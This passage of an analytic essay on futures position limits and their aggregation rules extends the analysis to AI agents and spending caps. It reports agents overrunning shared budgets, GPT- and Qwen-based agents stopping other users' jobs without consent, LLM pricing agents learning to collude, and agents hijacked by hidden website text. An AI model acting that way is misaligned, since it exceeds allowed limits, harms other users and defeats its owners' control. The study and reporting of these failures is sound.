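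The history of corners is hard to reconcile with the first part of this argument. Traders often attempted corners before 1922, and some made money. The Hunts and Amaranth lost fortunes, but the risk did not stop them from building their positions. The model is also static, so it leaves out the months when a trader builds a position and the days when lenders force its sale. The warning about market power is more useful, because it supports the old objection that limits make hedging more expensive.

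Even when large positions encourage manipulation, a cap may not prevent every form of it. *No-Arbitrage Commodity Option Pricing with Market Manipulation* (Aïd, Callegaro and Campi, 2020) models a commodity producer who has sold contracts whose value depends on how much the price moves. If the producer can make prices more volatile only by disrupting its own output, it does so only when its contract position is above a certain size. Below that size, the lost production income outweighs the gain, so a cap could work well in this case. But if the producer can create volatility by spreading false information, it has an incentive to do so even with no contracts.

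In *Detecting Manipulation in Futures Markets*, Pirrong argues that deterring manipulation by punishing it afterwards is more efficient than preventing it, if investigators can detect it reliably. He uses the Ferruzzi soybean episode of 1989 to show how standard statistical methods can do this. Soybeans had been under a federal limit since 1951, so the episode also shows that a limit does not make a market safe. But detection alone deters few people while convictions remain hard to win.

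### Do limits prevent corners?

The best argument for limits as a defense against corners is still that a trader held to a quarter of the deliverable supply cannot demand more than exists. This argument does not depend on any theory of how speculation affects prices, though hidden accounts, exemptions and purchases of the physical commodity can defeat a limit.

Statistics add little evidence on whether limits work, because corners are rare and American grain markets have had limits since 1938. Researchers cannot observe the same modern wheat market without limits. The CFTC's economists suggested that limits might be why dramatic cases of excessive speculation are uncommon, but better surveillance, cheaper transport and larger markets could also explain it.

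The economists also cited Allen, Litov and Mei (2006), who studied historical corners in shares and commodities. They found that the risk of a corner can drive away arbitrageurs, traders who would otherwise sell when a price rose too high. A corner can therefore harm a market beyond the squeezed traders' losses. This finding supports preventing corners, but it does not show whether a position limit prevents them better than surveillance does.

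Pirrong (2001), in *Manipulation of Cash-Settled Futures Contracts*, showed that cash settlement is not always safer than physical delivery, although it looks like a simpler solution because nobody can demand goods that do not exist. For any cash-settled contract, an exchange can design a physically delivered one that is harder for a large long to corner but easier for large shorts to manipulate. This weakens his earlier argument that limits should apply only to longs, at least for contracts designed this way.

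### Did speculators raise the price of oil?

The largest dispute about speculation was over its effect on prices in general. In May 2008 Michael Masters, a hedge fund manager, told a Senate committee that index funds were driving up commodity prices. Oil reached about $145 a barrel that summer and then fell to near $30. According to the Cato Institute's *No Theory No Evidence No Problem*, by 2010 suspicion of speculators had led the CFTC to propose limits on energy futures and had influenced bills on carbon trading.

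Many researchers used a Granger test, which checks whether past changes in speculators' positions improve price predictions based on past prices alone. If funds buy this week and prices tend to rise next week, the test may detect a link. Most of these studies found no evidence that speculation had distorted prices. But the test may miss an effect if prices rise at the moment the funds buy, because last week's purchases may not help predict this week's price. Public data also combine contracts for different delivery months, each of which has its own price.

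Sanders, Irwin and Merrin (2010) compared different commodity markets and argued that speculative-bubble explanations fail under close examination. They reasoned that index funds buy on a predictable schedule, so other traders would sell to them if their purchases pushed prices too high. This argument is persuasive in normal conditions, when traders have money to bet against the funds. Cheng, Kirilenko and Xiong (2012) found evidence that some Granger tests may miss the effects of speculation during financial stress.

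Frenk and Turbeville (2011), writing for the campaign group Better Markets, argued that when index funds sell expiring crude oil and wheat contracts and buy later ones, they raise later prices relative to nearer ones. Even if they were right, a wider gap between two delivery months does not show that oil or wheat became more expensive overall.

Another approach is to look for stored oil. If speculation pushes the price above its normal level, consumers should use less, and the unused oil has to be stored. Suppose the world consumes 80 million barrels a day and speculation raises the price by 20 percent. If each 10 percent increase in price reduces consumption by 1 percent, 144 million barrels would accumulate in 90 days. If consumption is only a tenth as sensitive to price, the total would be 14.4 million barrels, which would be much harder to detect.

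Several economists concluded that speculative storage could explain the whole rise in oil prices in 2007 and 2008 only if consumption responded unusually little to price. But they mostly counted oil in American tanks. Producers who expect higher prices can also leave oil in the ground, and inventory figures do not include that oil.

James Hamilton's 2009 study, which the CFTC's economists considered one of the strongest, attributed most of the increase in oil prices to supply that failed to grow and demand that hardly responded to price. Hamilton thought speculation might have made the later fall faster and deeper. Einloth (2009), using the benefit firms get from having oil on hand, concluded that speculation played a role in the climb from $100 to $140 a barrel but not in the fall.

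Researchers at two regional Federal Reserve banks disagreed as well. Plante and Yücel (2011), in Dallas, thought the oil futures market had behaved like a healthy market. Juvenal and Petrella (2012), in St. Louis, found that speculation had played a significant role in both the rise and the fall of oil prices. According to the review Conaway released, the St. Louis researchers had attributed to speculation a statistical pattern that could have had other causes.

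Studies that favored ordinary supply and demand had similar weaknesses. Kilian and Murphy (2010) used shipping costs to measure world economic activity, but ships burn fuel made from oil. Shipping costs and oil prices may therefore be linked because expensive oil raises shipping costs, rather than because a busy economy raises oil prices.

### Total speculation and the size of one trader

Most of this research has a more basic problem as evidence about position limits, because it measures how much speculation there is in total. A common measure is the T index, which the economist Holbrook Working devised in 1960. When hedgers hold more short contracts than long ones, it is:

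T = 1 + speculators' short contracts ÷ hedgers' long and short contracts combined

If hedgers are short 100 contracts and long 50, speculators must hold at least 50 long contracts to balance the market. If speculators are long 80 and short 30, T is 1 + 30 ÷ 150, or 1.2. Büyükşahin and Harris (2009) calculated a T of 1.41 for crude oil in 2008, similar to past levels in farm markets.

T is 1.2 whether 80 speculators hold one long contract each or one speculator holds all 80, but a position limit would affect only the speculator holding 80. Even conclusive proof that index investors raised oil prices would not show that a limit would lower prices, because thousands of small investors could hold the same total position.

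The effect of a limit also depends on its level. When the CFTC's economists wrote their review, the exchange could question a crude oil trader who held more than 20,000 contracts, and the CFTC was proposing a fixed limit of 109,200 contracts across all months. A study of speculators who never come close to holding 109,200 contracts cannot show what that limit would do.

### Do limits make prices less volatile?

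The evidence on volatility is somewhat less favorable to limits. CFTC economists Brunetti and Büyükşahin concluded in 2009 that normal speculation generally reduces volatility. Speculators who buy when prices are low and sell when they are high should have this effect. Haigh, Hranaiova and Overdahl (2007) found little connection between changes in hedge funds' positions and volatility in energy markets.

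Manera, Nicolini and Vignati (2013) distinguished heavy trading from large holdings. They measured short-term speculation by dividing daily volume by open interest, and long-term speculation with Working's index. They found that short-term speculation increased volatility and long-term speculation decreased it. These results raise doubts about a system that caps holdings and abandoned its limits on daily trading in 1979. However, the study did not measure the size of individual traders' positions, so it does not rule out that a few very large holders could be disruptive.

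Averages also obscure the periods that matter most, because a large speculator may steady prices for months and then have to sell quickly, as Amaranth did. The CFTC's economists noted some evidence that speculation is associated with higher volatility during financial stress, but cautioned that a common cause could explain both.

Position limits can increase volatility. Pliska and Shalen's theoretical work suggests that extreme limits reduce liquidity, and a large sale moves the price further when fewer traders can absorb it. The effect depends on how tight the limit is, so it is a better argument against very low limits than against all limits.

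### What happens when a limit changes

The most direct test would compare a market before and after its limit changed, but the CFTC's economists found few opportunities to do so. They cited a 1981 report on silver, in which staff observed that Chicago's 1979 limit had not raised prices. The staff added that nobody could predict the effect of a limit, because so many other things influence prices.

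Comparing silver prices before and after a position limit can be misleading. The price rose sharply in the months after Chicago introduced its limit, while the Hunts were still buying in New York. It fell after New York also imposed a limit, but other restrictions and a lack of credit contributed to the fall.

The higher grain limits in the 2020 rule pose a similar problem. Russia's invasion of Ukraine disrupted wheat exports soon afterwards, so greater volatility in wheat prices would not show that the new limits were too high. Oats might serve as a comparison because their limit did not change, but the oat market is much smaller and has its own supply problems. The CFTC raised the limits partly because open interest had grown, so the markets were already changing.

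A convincing study would need data on which traders had been close to the old limit and whether they expanded their positions when it rose. If none did, the change could hardly have affected prices. The CFTC has this information, but the law restricts how much of it the agency can share with outside researchers.

### Negative oil and the nickel squeeze

Two recent price shocks involved traders who could not make or take delivery. Zimbidis and Sircar (2026), in *Negative Oil & Nickel Squeeze*, published a model of both that October. They divide traders into those who can handle delivery and those who must close their positions before it. The observed price is a weighted average:

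Observed price = (1 − e) × normal price + e × distorted price

The weight e is the net position of traders who cannot handle delivery, as a share of open interest. The distorted price reflects the cost of being forced out. In a hypothetical oil market with 1,000 contracts outstanding, these traders are long 700 and short 200, so e is 0.5. If the normal price is $15 and the distorted price is minus $45, oil trades at minus $15. If e were 0.2, it would trade at $3. In the full model, the distorted and observed prices affect each other.

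Suppose one bank holds 400 of those 700 long contracts and a new limit makes it sell 300. If refiners with storage tanks buy them, e falls to 0.2. If three other funds without tanks buy them, e stays at 0.5 and the price is still negative. A limit on each trader helps only if it moves contracts to traders who can take delivery, or if the smaller holders close their positions earlier.

Bank of China was in a similar position during the real collapse on April 20, 2020. It had sold an oil investment to retail customers and bought American futures to cover it. It had to sell the futures that day through trading at settlement, and when buyers ran out, the remaining orders went into the ordinary market. Many small bets by savers thus reached the market as one bank's sales. About 88 percent of the contracts still outstanding that morning were closed during the day.

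Zimbidis and Sircar do not test position limits. Because they cannot observe which traders were unable to take delivery, they calculate how large the imbalance would have to be to produce the actual prices. Their work is therefore a plausible explanation of the collapse, but not independent evidence of its cause.

The trapped traders in the nickel market held short positions. On March 8, 2022, the price on the London Metal Exchange reached $101,365 a ton before the exchange suspended trading and canceled the day's trades. Some of the short sellers were producers hedging a grade of nickel that the exchange did not accept for delivery, so they had to buy back their contracts even though they had plenty of metal.

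A cap on short positions could have reduced the number of contracts any one producer had to buy back, which is a reason for limits to cover shorts as well as longs. But warehouse stocks had fallen from 173,000 tonnes the previous September to about 80,000 in late February, so a limit set at a quarter of the September stocks would have been 43,250 tonnes, or 54 percent of what remained. American metals limits would also have been poorly suited, because they cover only the spot month and the price that soared was for three-month delivery. A producer hedging physical nickel might well have qualified for an exemption.

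## Counting AI agents and their copies as one holder, 2024 to 2026

An AI agent is a program, usually built on a language model, that plans and carries out tasks such as booking travel or buying supplies. Each running copy is an instance, and an instance can start others, called subagents, to do parts of its task. Arthur Cutten had to use the names of friends and relatives to open his 32 grain accounts, whereas someone with one subscription can start 40 agents within minutes. A cap on each agent therefore restricts its owner only if someone counts the owner's agents together.

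The same arithmetic causes problems even when nobody is hiding anything. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes an organization that gives a team of agents a shared daily pool of credits for an online service. Each agent uses the credits whenever they help with its own task, and the team runs out well before the next day's credits arrive.

### What companies cap now

By late 2026 several companies let customers cap what their agents spend. Many of these caps cover one session, meaning a single run of an agent and its subagents. In Anthropic's *Session budgets*, all the agents in a session draw on one dollar budget. Docker's *Budget*, which describes a different agent system, explains that agents share a budget because with separate allowances a run could multiply the cap by the number of subagents it started.

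That protection ends with the session. At Docker, each session gets a new budget. Anthropic's customers can also set a budget on a deployment, a standing setup that starts sessions, but each session gets the full amount. A $20 budget on a deployment that starts 50 sessions therefore allows $1,000 of spending in total.

LiteLLM's *Agent Iteration Budgets*, which covers software that passes requests to different companies' models, identifies a session by an ID the caller supplies. A caller who supplies a new ID therefore gets a new allowance, though LiteLLM does not discuss this.

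Payment services have similar caps. AWS's *Create a payment session* describes an optional budget for each time-limited session, and Coinbase's *Introducing Agentic Wallets* lists caps per session and per transaction. Stripe's *Process payment credentials from an agent* describes a payment token for one seller, with a maximum amount and an expiry date. According to Stripe's *Giving agents the ability to pay*, customers had to approve every purchase when the company launched a consumer wallet for agents, so adding up the purchases was left to them.

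A few controls reach further:

- OpenAI's *Spend limits* describes a monthly limit that applies to all of an organization's projects together.
- Stripe's *Issuing for agents* lets a business give each agent its own virtual card. Under Stripe's *Issuing spending controls*, a limit on the cardholder covers all of that person's cards.
- Circle, which issues digital dollars, offers one transfer limit that applies across every supported blockchain of a common type.

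These come closest to aggregation, but each works only inside one company's system. The names can also be misleading. In Anthropic's *Claude apps gateway spend limits*, an administrator can set a "group" cap of $100 a day, but the cap applies to each member separately, so a group of fifty contractors could spend $5,000 a day.

All these controls cap what a customer's agents spend, and none caps what they hold at one time. Spending caps suit computing services, because nobody can store a used token, the unit of text by which model companies charge. But they don't stop an agent from building up a large holding of goods. An agent allowed to spend $100 a day can accumulate $6,000 worth of concert tickets in 60 days. An agent that buys a $60 ticket, resells it and buys another at the same price that day exceeds the cap, although it never holds more than one ticket. So far these companies have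 built the equivalent of the CFTC's old daily trading limits, but not of its position limits.

### Who would share a limit

The CFTC wrote its aggregation tests for people and companies, so we have to infer how they apply to agents. Suppose a ticket reseller named Reed has a parent agent that directs 40 subagents. Reed's brother runs ten agents for himself, and the brothers' agents exchange messages about who will buy which seats. Cole, a stranger, uses the same model as Reed and the same instructions, which both copied from a public forum.

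| Test | Reed's 40 subagents | The brother's agents | Cole's agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ownership | Count with Reed | Separate | Separate |
| Control | Count with Reed | Separate, unless Reed or his agent directs them | Separate |
| Agreement | Not needed, since Reed is one person | Count with Reed | Separate |
| Identical strategy, for one person's holdings | Count with Reed | Separate | Separate |
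| Identical strategy, extended to everyone | Count with Reed | Count with Reed if their instructions match | Wrongly count with Reed |

The last row goes beyond the CFTC's rule, which combines only one person's holdings. No single test covers both Reed's subagents and his brother's agents but excludes Cole, unless the agreement test starts from owners who have already been identified.

### Finding the owner

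Ownership is the most natural starting point because the tickets belong to Reed, not to the software that bought them. The difficulty is linking each agent to him. Chan, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Infrastructure for AI Agents*, call this "identity binding" and compare it to license plates, which connect cars to drivers. An intermediary could keep the owner's name private and disclose it only to someone with a good reason to ask, much as internet providers can identify customers in a criminal investigation.

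One purpose of identity binding is to prevent Sybil attacks, in which one person creates many false identities. Chan and colleagues give the example of a man who defrauded Spotify of millions of dollars by generating music and streaming it from multiple fake accounts.

An identifier also has to work in more than one place. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (2025) distinguishes local identifiers, which are unique only within one system, from global ones, which work across the internet. If Reed's agents are number 17 at one ticket site and number 4,052 at another, neither site can calculate his total. NYMEX had the same problem with Amaranth's gas positions on ICE. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (South, Nagabhushanaradhya and colleagues, 2025) is a report on agent identity prepared for the OpenID Foundation, whose standards many websites use for sign-in.

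A regulator applying a position limit to AI agents would also have to decide which agents to count together. *Visibility into AI Agents* (2024) proposes identifiers that link an agent's actions to its user, its developer and the company that runs it. All three can help an investigator, but the user matters most for a cap on holdings. If a regulator grouped agents by developer, every customer of a popular model would share one limit, and one customer's purchases could stop another from buying.

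Even a good system of identifiers would miss some owners. *IDs for AI Systems* (Chan, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) acknowledges that people could lend their IDs or pass on what they bought, as adults sometimes buy alcohol for minors. People can also run agents on their own computers, where no company assigns an ID.

The ownership test can also count independent buyers as one holder. Two departments of a hospital might use agents to buy different supplies without either knowing what the other has ordered. The CFTC's exemption for independent affiliates would be hard to apply here, because it relies on separate staff and locked rooms, and two copies of one model can behave alike even with both in place.

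### Parents, subagents and hijackers

The control test is useful when an agent buys through other people's accounts. If Reed's parent agent places orders in the names of six friends, counting by ownership alone suggests seven buyers, but the control test treats them as one. The Kent family's wheat was a similar case.

Chan, Kolt and colleagues propose giving each agent instance an ID that links to the instance that started it and to any it starts. In their example, a scammer's agent creates subagents at several companies to make telephone calls. The phone company records each subagent's ID, and the police follow the links back to the parent agent and the person behind it. An ordinary access token for one website cannot identify an agent on other sites or connect subagents to their parent.

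The links are easy to break, however. A user can paste one instance's instructions into a new one by hand, leaving no record that the second came from the first. Companies could search for such copies by comparing a customer's inputs, but Chan and colleagues suggest that such invasive measures may be appropriate only when the stakes are high. If a user starts 40 separate sessions, there is also no parent agent to find, so the test would have to be based on the person's control over all 40.

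When an AI agent is hijacked, one person owns it and another controls it. *AI Identity* (2026) points out that an agent with a valid credential may be following an attacker's instructions instead of its owner's. If an attacker took over 200 shopping agents by planting hidden text on a website, an ownership test would divide the purchases among the 200 victims, while a control test would assign them all to the attacker, who owns none of the goods and may still be unidentified.

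### Coordination without an agreement

Under the agreement test, separate owners count as one trader if they or their agents have arranged to act together. AI agents that coordinate by sending messages can leave better evidence than the Hunts did, because the companies running them may keep the messages. But programs can also learn to coordinate without sending messages.

In *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (2020), Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues showed in simulations that pricing programs can learn to collude without communicating or being told to. The programs set prices for competing firms and learned by trial and error, with profit as the only goal. After a very large number of rounds, they usually charged well above the competitive price and typically gained 70 to 90 percent of the extra profit that a monopoly would have earned. When the researchers forced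 one program to cut its price, its rival cut too, and then both gradually raised their prices again. Human cartels use the same kind of punishment to discourage cheating.

These programs learned slowly, unlike most agents in use today. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (2024), Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer tested pricing agents that used ready-made language models. These agents reached high prices much sooner, and small changes in the wording of their instructions affected how high the prices went.

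*AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency* (Dou, Goldstein and Ji, 2025) simulated a market in which several programs had private information about an asset's value and learned how heavily to trade on it. The programs earned more profit than competition would allow. In some markets, they learned to punish a rival that traded too heavily. In others, they learned badly. A program that lost money by chance after trading heavily stopped trading heavily, and since all the programs had the same bias, they all traded cautiously.

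The CFTC's agreement test would probably not cover the second group, because its members behave alike without responding to one another. The first group is harder to classify. Thomas Flavin inferred an agreement from the Kents' conduct, and a pattern of punishment is also conduct from which an agreement might be inferred. But in the silver case Judge Lasker required more than similar trades. Judge Markey thought people could not act in concert without knowing it, and the owners of these programs might know nothing about the punishments.

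A position limit would also do little about this kind of collusion, even if a regulator counted all the programs as one trader. The programs profit by trading less than competing traders would, so they might never reach a limit on their combined holdings. Price-fixing law is better suited to the problem than aggregation rules are.

### Identical copies and unrelated customers

Copies of one model can also make the same choice by accident. In an experiment in *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026), nine agents with identical prompts each had to send a job to one of two services, without seeing what the others chose. They could complete eight jobs only if some chose differently from the rest. If each had picked the first service with 81 percent probability, they would have completed 7.29 jobs on average. In some runs, all nine chose the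 first service and completed fewer jobs than that.

This is weak evidence of an agreement but good evidence that separate copies may not be separate decision makers. The CFTC had a similar concern about two affiliated firms knowingly running the same program with the same settings.

Using the same model is not enough reason for people to share a limit. Suppose a storm is coming and 10,000 households each ask the same shopping assistant to buy one generator. Their combined demand could empty every store in the region, just as one very large buyer could, but a joint limit of 500 would stop 9,500 of them from buying one because of the software they used. The CFTC likewise declined to treat everyone who follows a commodity index as one trader. Stores could instead limit sales per household, or the developer could have the assistant's copies spread their orders among stores.

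The identical-strategy rule would add little for agents that one person owns outright, because the ownership rule already combines their positions. It could matter for an investor with small stakes in many funds that use the same trading agent, as in the earlier wheat-fund example.

### When a new identity is almost free

Owners are hard to count when accounts are easy to open, as they are on prediction markets, where people bet on events such as elections. Before the American election of 2024, four accounts on the market Polymarket bet heavily on Donald Trump. Polymarket investigated and said that one French trader controlled all four. The analysis firm Chainalysis later linked 11 accounts to him. Polymarket's trades appear on a public blockchain, so anyone could see what each account held, but not who owned the account.

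Public records therefore solve a different problem from the one that defeated the grain regulators, who had to obtain positions from brokers but could usually learn the customers' names. Nechepurenko warns that even identity checks cannot reveal every true owner or every bet placed elsewhere, and that stricter margin requirements may lead traders to split their positions among accounts.

AI agents make it even cheaper to split a position across accounts. *Toward Web 4.0* (2026) notes that systems that verify that someone is a unique human rely on biometrics or social connections, which agents lack. Anyone can duplicate an agent at almost no cost, and no current standard guarantees that agents can be counted as distinct.

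*AI Identity* raises the opposite possibility, that hundreds of instances could share one credential. This would be a serious flaw in a vote, because one owner could cast hundreds of ballots. It would make a cap on holdings easier to enforce, because everything the instances bought would count toward one total. The risk to a cap is that one owner could have many credentials. Enforcing it therefore requires a reliable link from each purchase to an owner, but not a reliable count of agents.

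Some plans for economies of agents depend on that link. *Virtual Agent Economies* (Tomašev et al., 2025) discusses auctions in which agents start with equal amounts of a virtual currency, so that their users have equal bargaining power. If Reed could register ten agents, he would start with ten times as much as Cole. *An Economy of AI Agents* (Hadfield and Koh, 2025) treats the institutions such markets would need as an open question.

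### A shared ledger for 40 subagents

Within one firm the problem is more manageable, because the owner is known and can make every purchase pass through the same check. Suppose Reed lets each of his 40 subagents hold up to $1,000 worth of tickets, measured by what they cost. Without a joint cap, the subagents could hold $40,000 worth. Reed wants no more than $10,000 in total, so he sets up a ledger that works as follows:

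1. A subagent requests permission to spend up to a stated amount.
2. The ledger checks the subagent's own cap and the joint cap. If there is room under both, it reserves the full amount in the same step.
3. If the purchase costs less than the reservation, the ledger releases the difference. If the purchase fails, it releases everything.
4. When the subagent sells the tickets, the ledger releases what they cost.

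The second stage must be a single step because the subagents work at the same time. Suppose each holds $225 in tickets, $9,000 in total, and two of them try to spend $700 each.

| Event | Ledger checks first and records later | Ledger checks and reserves in one step |
|---|---|---|
| First request for $700 | $1,000 free, approved | $1,000 free, approved, total now $9,700 |
| Second request, a moment later | $1,000 still shown as free, approved | $300 free, refused |
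| Total after the purchases | $10,400 | $9,700 |

With all 40 subagents, the error could be much larger. If each requested $700 before the ledger recorded any of the purchases, the ledger would approve all 40 requests, bringing the total to $37,000. Each subagent would be at $925, still within its own cap.

Heng (2026), in *Global Coherence*, observed this kind of failure in a test where a team of three agents was allowed 20 commands in total. The team exceeded the limit in all five runs, using about three times its allowance. When Heng showed the agents a live count, they still exceeded the limit in four runs out of five. They never exceeded it when the surrounding software kept the count and refused the 21st command. Five runs are too few to estimate a failure rate, but refusing the command enforces the limit whatever the agents do, while displaying the count works only if every agent heeds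 it.

Several commercial systems check a spending limit before recording the latest spending, so agents can exceed the limit. LiteLLM compares past spending with the cap before a call and adds the call's cost afterwards. At Anthropic, each agent in a session can finish one more request after the session reaches its budget, and OpenAI warns that spending can slightly exceed a limit while the update spreads through its systems. The delay hardly matters when a request costs a few cents, but it could matter a great deal for purchases, since Stripe's totals may lag by up to 30 seconds, long enough for 40 agents to buy tickets.

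Reed could still build his ledger on Stripe's cards, although Stripe does not present them as a way to do this. Stripe can ask a business to approve each purchase, and Reed's software could reserve the amount before answering. If the software did not answer within two seconds, the default limit, Stripe would apply the card's ordinary rules, so Reed would need those rules to be strict enough to rely on during an outage. Anthropic's gateway for developers has a similar weakness, because by default it lets requests through when it cannot reach its spending records.

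### Lost messages and smaller allowances

Releasing a reservation is harder than making one. Suppose a subagent reserves $700, but the ticket site's reply gets lost. After ten minutes the ledger records the purchase as failed and releases the money. Other subagents use up the joint cap of $10,000, and then the first order goes through, bringing the total to $10,700.

Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Fault-Tolerant Budget Conservation in Distributed Multi-Agent Delegation*, handle late completions and repeated messages by tying each reservation to one operation, a maximum charge and a unique key, so a repeated message cannot settle the same purchase twice. *Agent libOS* (2026) charges the full reservation when an outcome is unclear, unless there is a better measurement. Failed purchases can therefore take up room in the budget until somebody checks them.

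*Proof-Carrying Contracts* (2026) traces the basic method to a database technique that O'Neil published in 1986. In a test for *The Irreversibility Budget* (2026), reserving and confirming an amount took a median of 2.6 millionths of a second. The test ran in one computer's memory, so a ledger that had to survive a crash or serve several locations would be slower.

Reed could avoid a shared ledger by limiting each of the 40 subagents to $250, which would keep their combined purchases within the joint cap of $10,000. But no subagent could then buy a $700 block of seats, even if the other 39 held nothing. The CFTC's example of a holding company with an internal cap for each subsidiary has the same drawback.

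A middle course is to let a parent agent give subagents parts of its own budget. *Concordat* (2026) subtracts whatever a subagent receives from the parent's budget, so the two cannot spend the same money. An early version let a parent increase its own budget by giving a subagent a negative amount. *Token Budgets* (2026) catalogs 63 cases of agents overrunning their budgets and uses a programming language whose compiler rejects code that tries to spend one budget twice.

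Reed's ledger also needs a rule about sales. The cap would have little effect if a subagent could free up $700 by selling tickets to Reed's brother under an arrangement to get them back. The government refused to let Corn Products create hedges by trading with its own subsidiary, and the ledger could similarly release money only after a sale to an unconnected buyer. To apply that rule, Reed would again need to know whom the buyer's agent was acting for.

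### Sharing a cap among several owners

A ledger keeps the total below the cap, but it doesn't determine which agent should get the available money. If one subagent reserves $700 for poor seats, another may have to pass up better ones. The problem is worse when the agents work for different people.

Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026), in *Worse Together*, compared teams in which each user had a separate agent with a single agent that served everyone. In one setting, 4 to 16 researchers shared a computing budget too small for all their jobs. The results are shares of the best possible outcome:

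| Arrangement | Claude Opus 5 | Claude Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|
| One agent for everyone | 64% | 32% |
| Separate agents that could exchange messages | 30% | 12% |
| Separate agents with no messages | 7% | 2% |

In larger teams, many agents never acted. When Sonnet 5 agents could exchange messages, the share that ever acted fell from 66 percent in teams of four to 10 percent in teams of 16. Agents built on GPT and Qwen models stopped or shrank other users' jobs without consent about four to seven times per run.

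Messages did not help in every setting. In a simulated clinic where patients' agents competed for appointments, Opus 5's agents succeeded in 81 percent of cases without a message channel and 69.5 percent with one. Without the channel, they could still read shared notes and the calendar.

For the computing budget, Paliskara and colleagues added a leader agent to direct the others, and every version of this improved the result. When they told the leader to rank jobs by value, teams of four and eight did better than the single agent.

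Under the CFTC's tests, a leader is evidence of common control. Sixteen researchers with unrelated projects might therefore look like one holder because they used a leader to share a budget sensibly. The Hunts faced a similar conflict with their pooled reports. A single agent that serves everyone has the same problem, because it resembles a broker trading for many customers but lacks the independent trading programs that let a broker count those accounts separately.

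A ledger can partly solve this problem by approving or refusing each request without revealing who holds what. Users can then obey a joint cap without seeing one another's purchases. An agent can still infer from a refusal that the others hold a lot, but this reveals much less than the Hunts' reports did.

### Where the comparison with futures breaks down

Futures contracts are identical, so a regulator can add 300 contracts at one broker to 200 at another. Agents may hold tickets, hotel reservations, computing time and digital currency, which have no common unit. A limit in dollars would not measure an agent's share of the supply, since $10,000 might buy 1 percent of the seats at a stadium or every seat in a small theater. The CFTC sets its spot-month limits against deliverable supply, and a similar limit for agents would require a separate estimate for each kind of good. A dollar total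 also depends on whether holdings are counted at cost or at current value. Reed's ledger uses cost, so it counts a $700 block of seats as $700 even after its price has doubled.

Copying agents weakens penalties as well as the count of holders. A person banned from the futures exchanges needs someone willing to help them keep trading. Banning an agent has almost no effect, because its owner can start another with the same instructions. Penalties therefore have to apply to the owner, but regulators may be unable to find the owner of an agent run anonymously on a private computer.

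Futures also pass through a clearing house, and brokers report their large customers by name. Agents buy from thousands of sellers through cards, bank transfers and digital wallets, and no single institution handles all of these purchases. Reed can require his own subagents to use one ledger because he controls their money. A limit that applied to everyone would require sellers or payment companies to identify the owner behind each purchase and report it to a common register. Chan, Kolt and colleagues suggest starting with large financial transactions, where many sellers and banks already check their customers' identities.
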